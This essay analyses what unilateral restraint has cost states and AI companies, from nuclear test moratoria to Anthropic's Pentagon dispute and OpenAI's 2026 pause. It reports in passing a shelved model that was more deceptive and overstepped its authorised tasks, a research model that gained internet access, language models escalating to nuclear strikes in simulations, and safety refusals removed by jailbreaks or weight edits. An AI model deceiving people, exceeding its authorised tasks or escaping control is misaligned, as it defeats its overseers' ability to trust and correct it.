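
In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Such tests scatter debris that can hit other spacecraft. The United States had last destroyed a satellite this way in 2008 and kept its missiles, so it gave up very little. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson credits the pledge with a supporting resolution at the UN General Assembly that December and endorsements from 54 companies in 17 countries. In 2025 Italy proposed considering a legally binding version.

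Russia and China responded negatively. In the same annex, Tong Zhao argues that the two countries are now more likely to oppose a sensible measure if Washington proposes it, and suggests letting neutral countries lead. The pledge has earned the United States some diplomatic credit but has not led the rivals whose tests worry it most to show restraint.

Russia had a similar disappointment with missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States announced in February 2019 that it was leaving because Russia had broken the treaty by building a banned cruise missile. The next day Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. It later offered mutual inspections, but Washington showed no interest in discussing the moratorium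 until early 2022. Russia ended it in August 2025.

NATO believed that Russia had already deployed the banned missile, so it saw the offer to hold back as a way for Russia to keep an existing advantage. Russia had displayed the missile in January 2019 to show that it complied with the treaty, but most NATO governments ignored the event. Later reports gave them more reason for doubt. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) mentions reported use of the missile in 2022, when the moratorium was still supposed to apply. Russia also fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024.

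The Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, also writing in the annex, argues that the moratorium still did some good. He says Russia made no deployments of meaningful scale until mid-2025, which somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. He treats the Oreshnik launch as a test, not a deployment. But he concedes that critics could attribute the lack of deployments to limited industrial capacity, in which case Russia gave up almost nothing by observing the moratorium and was barely restrained by it.

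When the New START treaty on strategic weapons expired in February 2026, Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Stefanovich wrote in March that both countries still seemed to be observing them. This condition makes the promise much less risky for Russia than a unilateral renunciation, but it also lets Russia abandon the limits by claiming that the United States has exceeded them.

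### How often a return came, and what silence cost

| Step | Rival's answer in kind | Other or later return |
|---|---|---|
| Test pause, 1958 | Yes, until September 1961 | Partial test ban in 1963 |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | None in 19 months | Joint experiment in 1988, two treaties in force in 1990 |
| American tactical cuts, 1991 | Yes, after eight days | American test halt in 1992, prompted by the Soviet one |
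| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | None in six and a half years | Perhaps a slower arms race in Europe |
| American anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | None from Russia or China | UN resolution and company endorsements |

Rivals reciprocated in two of the five cases, and in one of those two the reciprocation ended suddenly. The 1969 renunciation could be counted as reciprocated or not, since the Soviet Union signed a treaty and then broke it. Because these are famous cases rather than a random sample, the true rate may well be lower. If a state expects a two-in-five chance of reciprocation, taking a step solely to get a rival to reciprocate is worthwhile only if the benefit of reciprocation is at least two and a half times the value of what the state gives up.

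In most of the unanswered steps, states gave up so little that even a small chance of an answer could have justified the step. The Soviet Union lost 19 months of tests, Russia held back missiles that it may not have been able to build in large numbers, and the United States gave up anti-satellite tests that it had little need to conduct. All three could quickly reverse their decisions. The most lasting damage came from the pause that the Soviet Union did join. It suddenly resumed testing in 1961, and American officials were still refusing a moratorium for that reason 24 years later.

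## What AI restraint has cost states and companies so far

AI restraint means deciding not to build or deploy an AI system, or limiting its uses. Its cost is harder to measure than that of a pause in nuclear testing, when outsiders could count the tests a state missed. Several governments have adopted such limits on military AI, but there is no public sign that any cancelled a weapon as a result. A few companies have lost contracts or time, and their losses are easier to see.

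### Human control over nuclear weapons

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the NPT that they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This covers warnings as well as launch orders, so a person must also be involved when a computer warns a president of incoming missiles. But "involvement" is vague enough that an officer who glances at the warning before passing it on is arguably involved.

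Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement when they met in Peru in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not mention the warnings and advice that lead up to a decision, and neither country can verify what the other's computers do.

The three Western governments probably gave up nothing they wanted. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated system that could order nuclear retaliation if an attack came too fast for the president to respond. But the United States already has a good substitute in its missile submarines, which could retaliate after a first strike. The commitments may make an accidental war slightly less likely, but most of that benefit would exist without them if no government was planning to let a computer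 make the decision.

The 2022 promise appears to stand, but the United States has withdrawn one of the rules that supported it. Guidance that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from removing humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. In June 2026, President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* rescinded both documents. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex. A Senate defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

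### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires only that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though many people believe the Pentagon bans them. A person might exercise that judgment by approving each target, or by deciding hours earlier to release a weapon over a particular area.

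CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in each decision to attack. It found that even a four-star general, Mike Murray, had misread the policy in 2021. CSIS was describing the original 2012 version, but the 2023 revision did not add such a requirement. A Pentagon official repeated the misreading in 2026, telling NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people still can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

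The directive's known cost is the time and money that programmes spend on testing and review. The military would want much of the testing anyway, because a weapon that attacks the wrong targets endangers its own side. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision imposed no major new limits and turned a vague review process into a clear procedure. That may have helped developers by showing them which steps they had to follow.

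Outsiders cannot rule out a larger cost, because the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review. Reviewers could have rejected one without anyone outside knowing. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) deals with notification when the department waives the directive's requirements, which should at least show how often it waives them.

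Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to update the directive and told it to review the text every year, so the 2023 wording is a reliable guide to American policy only until then. There is no sign that the directive has held the United States back. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

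### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

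*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the text weakened over the week. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night the majority offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" and left open whether it would be binding. Russia still objected. By 3:30 in the morning the members had dropped the reference to prohibitions and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Because this requires consensus, any member can also block the result in 2028.

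The talks have put no state at a military disadvantage, because no state accepted a new limit. Some observers now suggest a separate process outside the consensus rules, like the one that produced the Ottawa Convention banning landmines. The United States and Russia stayed out of that convention and would probably stay out of a treaty made the same way.

Reports differ on how widely armies already use autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* says they are "here – and spreading fast". Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely deployed. Both descriptions can be true of a weapon at an early stage. If the second is right, members of even a strict ban would have lost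 little so far, but that is weak evidence of how much they would lose once the weapons are common.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, has lost more through restraint than any government. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their products. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.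 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion, which is the source of this chronology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm.

Federal courts have split over the designations. In August a court in California, ruling on a parallel designation made under a different law, found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk, and accepted that Anthropic's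 ability to influence its own models was part of the danger.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

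The direct loss was modest for a company of Anthropic's size. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) puts Anthropic's July 2025 Pentagon contract at $200 million. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and at that rate the whole contract equals about 1.4% of one year's revenue. The designation does wider damage because it also keeps Claude out of work that other contractors do for the Pentagon.

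The June memorandum added to the pressure by telling agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It also requires that no company be able to disable or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describe the contract rule as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies can grant exceptions to the rule for up to a year. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) says the National Security Agency still uses one of Anthropic's models under such an exception. The memorandum's public text names no company, so the claim needs better evidence, but if it is true, at least one agency found Claude hard to replace.

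Competitors were ready to take Anthropic's place. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon had given OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts with the same maximum value as Anthropic's. The day after Anthropic refused, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement contained similar principles on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those principles do constrain the Pentagon, it may have objected less to the limits than to a company having the power to enforce them.

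The military lost very little, because Anthropic's two prohibitions still left it a great deal of room to use Claude. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran. There is also no sign that Anthropic's refusal slowed American work on autonomous weapons. The company gained mostly in reputation. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps soon after the refusal, and a promise is easier to believe once a company has kept it at some loss to itself.

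### The promise to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up with them. In the same month, February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It made the argument about companies that critics make about states that disarm unilaterally: if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

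Anthropic based its decision to drop its promise to pause on a prediction about its competitors. It had no measured loss to cite, because the promise had never led to an announced pause. The prediction is plausible, since several companies make models of similar quality and customers can switch between them quickly, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in believing it. A promise to pause places no burden on a company until it applies, so the company has most reason to drop it just as it is about to become useful.

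Dropping the promise damaged the company's reputation. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. It is unknown whether Anthropic has lost customers or staff as a result.

### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

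OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed eleven days later, on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's account of the episode, says that such training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Axios reported that OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August, which would bring the total to about 25 days. Neither pause stopped all of the company's work.

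During the September pause, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the newspaper, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

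OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost weeks rather than a generation of technology, plus whatever it had spent preparing the abandoned release. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, but it would almost certainly have done so anyway, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI lost many customers in the meantime. The stricter safety requirements may set OpenAI back more than the pause did, because OpenAI says they are slowing its releases generally.

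These losses also overstate how much restraint hurt OpenAI. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and releasing it could have led to lawsuits or an expensive recall. OpenAI gave up a model that its own tests had already shown to be less valuable, much as states tend to give up weapons they no longer want, and it got better containment in return. The episode weakens Anthropic's argument a little, since a leading company stopped for eleven days without visibly losing its position. It is much weaker evidence about a year-long pause, which would give competitors time to train and release several new models.

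### Why a company's losses say little about a state's

Anthropic's largest loss came from its own government. The Pentagon was a customer with legal powers over its other suppliers, so it could cancel Anthropic's work and also keep those suppliers from using Claude in their work. Anthropic warned that American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to the Law360 report *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. No authority has comparable power over the United States. If it limited its own autonomous weapons, Russia or China might take advantage, but neither could exclude it from a market by declaring it a supply risk.

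When a company turns down military work, its country can also lose much less than the company does, because a competitor can take the work. Suppose a company turns down a $200 million contract and a domestic competitor takes it with a model that is almost as good. The company loses $200 million in sales, but the country loses only the small difference in quality and the expense of switching, perhaps $10 million. If the government itself decided not to use such models for a military task, no other supplier could step in, and the armed forces would have to do the task another way or not at all. That loss could be close to zero or very large depending on the substitute, so a company's lost sales are of almost no use in estimating it.

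A company can also act alone without leaving its country exposed, because the government can easily switch to another supplier. This also makes the company's restraint less effective. Under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy, the Senate's proposed limits on AI would, if enacted, bind the department whichever supplier it chose. No company would lose a contract to a competitor for insisting on the same limits, but the United States would bear any military disadvantage they caused.

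## Which findings from weapons history apply to military AI

The weapons cases are the better evidence of what a state would lose by restraining its military AI, though none fits closely. AI companies' lost sales are a poor guide. A state could decide not to build a system, much as the United States gave up biological weapons. It could build the system but design it not to attack first, much as China and India keep nuclear weapons but have promised not to use them first. It could also join a ban on autonomous weapons that its rivals reject, as Finland did with the ban on landmines.

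### Not building a system

Soviet officials doubted Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons partly because they thought the work had moved to universities and private companies. They were wrong, but a rival could correctly suspect this of AI, since companies and universities do most AI research. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and think a promise to keep it out of all warfare would be as impractical as a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industry. A state that wants to renounce military AI therefore has to name a particular system it will not build, such as a swarm of drones that chooses its own human targets.

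A state that renounced military AI could still rebuild it from its civilian industry, whether or not it wanted that option. Nixon could have kept a biological weapons factory on standby, and his renunciation was easier to believe because he didn't. A government with a large AI industry has no such choice, because companies will keep improving models that its armed forces could adapt. It could probably rebuild faster than the United States could have in 1969, but it would have more trouble convincing others that it had stopped.

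The comparison also fails because American officials could say roughly what biological weapons were worth by 1969, while nobody can say this about a system that doesn't exist. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer version of Lamberth and Scharre's argument, points out that early bans are easier in that no army depends on the weapon yet, but harder in that governments dislike giving up something that may prove decisive. Governments may also renounce the wrong thing. In 1899 they banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released chlorine from canisters instead.

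Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that dangerous abilities can appear as a by-product when developers make an AI model more capable in general. A developer that had promised to avoid these abilities would therefore have to find and suppress them, whereas a state that renounces biological weapons does not risk building them by accident.

### Building a system that refuses to attack first

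Leaders can break a no-first-use pledge, such as China's, within hours. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. An AI system trained to follow it might refuse to help a leader who ordered a surprise attack. If the training worked perfectly, this would be a stronger promise than China's.

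Users have often got models to do things that developers had trained them to refuse. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also remove its refusals cheaply. A government would normally hold the weights of its own military models, so a rival has little reason to trust those models' refusals more than it trusts the government.

Outsiders would also have less physical evidence of whether a state was keeping a pledge about military AI. Foreign analysts judge China's no-first-use pledge partly by whether its warheads are on missiles or in storage, but an AI model that refuses to attack can run on the same computers as one that doesn't.

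It is also harder to say who attacked first. Everyone knows when a nuclear weapon has exploded, but states disagree about who started a smaller conflict. For example, an Indian model would probably have classified India's strikes of May 2025 as a response to an attack, while a Pakistani model would probably have classified them as an attack.

Rules on how militaries may use a weapon have held up less well in war than complete bans. Early in the First World War, Germany tried to obey a rule that submarines must surface and give warning before sinking merchant ships. Surfacing left the submarines vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. In August 1940, German bombers flew off target and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both countries abandoned the restraint they had shown in bombing cities. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules which soldiers can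 break by accident are hard to maintain. No-first-use pledges have never been tested in this way, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### Joining a ban that rivals reject

If the countries that want binding rules on autonomous weapons made a treaty of their own, members near Russia would be in much the same position as Finland after it joined the landmine ban in 2012. Ukraine's experience with landmines suggests that Russia would build what it wanted either way. The treaty would then do almost nothing to restrain Russia, and the members' loss would depend on how well other weapons could replace the ones they gave up.

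An autonomous drone can be identical to one that a soldier steers except for its software, so a ban on autonomous drones would be harder to verify than a ban on victim-activated landmines, which have a different trigger from mines that a soldier fires by wire. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could instead ban something visible, such as all small armed drones, including those that people fly. Nixon similarly gave up toxins to make his renunciation of germ weapons more believable, and he lost almost nothing by it. But a country next to Russia would lose far more from a verifiable ban on all small armed drones than from an unverifiable ban on autonomous ones, because small armed drones are one of the most effective weapons of the war in Ukraine.

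Rearming after leaving a treaty on autonomous weapons should be easier than it was for Finland after it left the landmine ban. Finland found that most of its usual suppliers had stopped making landmines, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not close the companies that make chips, cameras and models. The notice period for leaving would matter more than it does for landmines, however, because the technology changes so quickly. The landmine ban requires six months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

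### Military value and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre's framework helps explain which of these restraints a state might keep. They think arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. It is desirable when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value. It is feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and few countries have to agree.

The framework was designed for mutual agreements. According to the framework, restraint lasts mainly because states fear a reply in kind. A state that gives up a weapon alone needs nobody's consent, but it loses this deterrent because it can no longer threaten to answer with the same weapon.

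Many armed forces regard AI as "game-changing", which makes a general renunciation unattractive, but its value varies widely by use. Letting a computer order a nuclear launch has so little value that the United States, Britain and France could easily promise that humans would make that decision. Software that finds tanks in satellite images is useful, and few people find it horrifying. Autonomous weapons that attack people are also useful, but many governments find them horrifying, so agreement on them is harder.

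States sometimes give up weapons of high military value. CNAS points out that the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and aim, yet most states have given gas up. But they did so largely together, and they feared retaliation, so this is weak evidence about what one state would do alone. CNAS's example of a unilateral step is much smaller. Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers who carried it. Some AI systems might also endanger the side that uses them.

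### Substitutes and the nuclear deterrent

When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, its nuclear and chemical weapons could replace them almost completely. A state that restrained its military AI could still rely on nuclear weapons to deter attacks on its survival, but they would help much less against smaller threats. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not stop India from bombing its air bases, and they would be no better at stopping a rival's AI from breaking into its computer networks. Against such threats, the state would have to use people, ordinary software and conventional weapons in place of AI, and these may become steadily worse substitutes as the rival's AI improves.

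Some people think AI could also defeat nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. An AI might locate submarines and mobile missiles, or design a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived a first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a reply from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures. The paper adds that AI might in some respects make nuclear weapons easier to protect.

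Fearon's view seems more likely for the next few years, because an attacker has to destroy almost every weapon at the first attempt, and a single mistake could lead to the loss of several of its cities. But a state could not repair its deterrent quickly if he is wrong. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of the next generation of American missile submarines. Its construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031.

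### How quickly a pause becomes a gap

Finland's old landmines followed a 1960s design, so a mine factory that reopened after ten years would have missed very little technical progress, whereas an AI developer would miss a great deal in ten months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

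At that rate, a developer that stopped for six months would fall behind by a factor of about three, and one that stopped for a year by a factor of ten. OpenAI's eleven-day pause would have set it back about 7%. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, or roughly a factor of four. If the United States stopped for a year and China kept its pace, the United States would end up five months behind, or a factor of 2.6.

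The doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affects every model by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons.

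It is less clear that the ratio measures anything an army cares about. Models do worse at work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's use in their own work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. War involves a lot of judgement and few answers that a computer can check, so a tenfold gap on software tasks might be much smaller on a battlefield. Cyberattacks are an exception because they are software tasks.

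The pace of AI progress may also be increasing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own help with research probably explains most of the increase. If that is right, a pause next year would give up more progress than an equally long pause last year.

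How much of this gap counts as rebuilding time depends on who stops. If only the armed forces hold back, they can later adapt a commercial model, and T is the time they need to test it and train people to use it. If the whole country stops, its developers have to catch up with a rival that is still advancing. Copying would help them because it is quicker than inventing. Lamberth and Scharre note that open versions of two early OpenAI models appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. But a country that restarts and only matches its rival's pace will stay behind by the full length of its pause.

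### Restrictions that an update can remove

A state can lift a restriction held in software almost immediately, so the expected loss from adopting one is small. Suppose a weapon would be worth $100 billion more than its substitute in a crisis that has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected loss from giving up the weapon is $4 billion if restoring it takes two years, but about $5 million if restoring it takes a day.

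A state's promise to renounce military AI is hard to believe because software can be changed so quickly. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors had left. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked like the permitted SS-25 from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, but no instrument can yet measure what an AI system will do in a war.

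A rival would also have to believe that the state had no other, unrestricted systems. Inspectors struggled to account for all of South Africa's uranium, and a copy of a model is far easier to hide. Training a new frontier model is harder to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which Lamberth and Scharre think governments could track. Tracking chips would become less effective over time as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a developer would need only a sixteenth as much after three years.

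Developers also have secrets to protect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A company or a government would probably show a foreign rival much less.

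States could make a restriction more believable by building it into chips, though Patell and Guest cite an estimate that suitable hardware might take several years to develop. A state that did this would also need longer to reverse the restriction. It would be accepting that delay in exchange for credibility, as Nixon did when he closed the biological weapons factory.

A state that renounced military AI would probably save little money. Cancelling all four of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies would have saved at most $800 million. If the state then needed more soldiers to do the work, it could pay more overall, as Finland did when it replaced its mines. It might earn some goodwill from the countries that want a treaty, as the United States did with its promise about anti-satellite tests.

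### Why AI restraint might cost more

Germ weapons would have mattered in one unusual kind of war, whereas AI could help with intelligence, planning, supply and repairs in almost any crisis. A broad restraint on military AI therefore raises both V and p, the yearly chance of needing what the state gave up. If p is 10% instead of 2%, the expected loss is five times as large, if everything else stays the same.

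Cheating would also be easier to hide with military AI than with biological weapons. Western governments had little good evidence even of the enormous Soviet biological weapons programme until a scientist defected. A few dozen people could remove the restrictions from an existing military model, and so small a group would produce fewer defectors and do nothing that satellites could photograph.

The selection effect also makes the weapons cases look too reassuring, because armed forces want AI now. Finland, which is paying to get its mines back, and Ukraine, which may have lost a valuable deterrent, are better guides to the consequences of giving up something with lasting value.

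These arguments are persuasive against a broad, lasting pause by one country. They are much weaker against narrow limits, because a government that chooses its own limits will usually restrict uses it values little. Because of this selection effect, the small losses from narrow limits are not evidence that a broader restraint would do little harm.

### Why it might cost less

A state that gives up some offensive uses of AI can still use it to repair flaws in its own software, track incoming missiles and guard its bases. The United States kept its defensive research after renouncing biological weapons in 1969, but then neglected it. A state loses little by giving up offensive weapons only if it keeps funding its defences.

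Some offensive systems may do their owner more harm than good. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, act as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Those models are now old, and a simulation is poor evidence of what a tested military system would do. But if a system might start a war that its owner doesn't want, its value to the owner (V) can be negative, in which case the owner gains by giving it up.

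Rendall and colleagues worry that AI far more intelligent than people might escape human control and endanger everyone, including the country that built it. Weapons have hurt their owners before, as Australia's minefield in Vietnam did. Australia could have avoided that danger by not laying the mines, but a country that declines to build a superintelligence is still in danger if its rival builds one.

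### Restraint and preventive war

A country far ahead in AI may frighten a rival into attacking before it is too late. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reduce this danger. The rival fears what they call "trampling", in which the United States uses an overwhelming advantage from AI to threaten the rival's survival. A rival that expected this might risk nuclear war to prevent it. If holding back makes the rival less afraid, the United States gains security.

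In one model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The leader first signals restraint, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. The leader can't prove good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would spend the money too. A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is larger than the gain from dominating the rival, and damage to the leader's reputation is unlikely to be that large.

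Patell and Guest therefore consider stronger penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. Even this might not be enough, because powerful AI could make any penalty that seems large today look trivial. Future leaders may also want to use an advantage that current leaders would have left alone.

But the rival doesn't have to be fully convinced. In their model, it attacks only if it expects more harm from waiting than from war. Suppose being trampled would do it 100 units of harm and a war would do it 40, so that it attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 40%. It thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can provide such an advantage, an 80% chance that the United States will get there first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 51% chance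 of being trampled, so it attacks. If American restraint lowers only the last figure, to 60%, the total falls to 38% and the rival holds back, although it still thinks the United States would probably trample it given the chance.

The danger of preventive war may be small to begin with. Rendall and colleagues suspect that most policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might also fail to stop the other side's programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

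The weapons cases support the fear that progress in military AI could provoke preventive war more than they support renunciation as a way to avoid it. Soviet officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969 despite China's no-first-use pledge, and they did not believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons either. Any benefit would also be limited to countries near the front in AI, since nobody has a reason to start a preventive war against a country that is well behind.

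### An example: an AI that refuses to start an attack

A state could give its forces an AI system that helps to repel attacks but refuses to help start one. Patell and Guest call such weapons "active shields". The restriction limits the state less than it seems to, because a state chooses when to start a war and can usually remove the restriction beforehand or plan the attack without AI. The state loses most if it learns that an enemy is about to strike and it has only hours to strike first.

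Wrong refusals are a greater danger. The system has to determine whether an attack has happened, and an enemy will try to hide the evidence. It might also refuse to support a counterattack on foreign soil, such as Ukraine's advance into Russia's Kursk region in 2024. The owner, in turn, is tempted to feed the system false evidence of an attack so that it will help with a first strike. Patell and Guest think simpler limits would be harder to fool. For example, a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to detect its own location.

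The numbers in this example are invented. Each year there is a 2% chance that the state wants to strike first, in which case the AI would be worth $100 billion more than human planning. There is also a 2% chance each year that the state has to defend itself, and a 5% chance that the system wrongly refuses to help. A wrong refusal does less damage if the restriction is in software, because operators can remove it during the war.

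| | Restriction in software | Restriction in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to remove it | One month | Three years |
| Loss from attacks not made: 2% × 100 × removal time in years | 0.2 | 6 |
| Damage from one wrong refusal | 100 | 500 |
| Loss from wrong refusals over ten years: 2% × 10 × 5% × damage | 1 | 5 |
| Harm from rivals' response (R) | 0 | −20 |
| Money saved (M) | 0 | −5 |
| Diplomatic return (D) | 1 | 5 |
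| Net cost | 0.2 | −9 |

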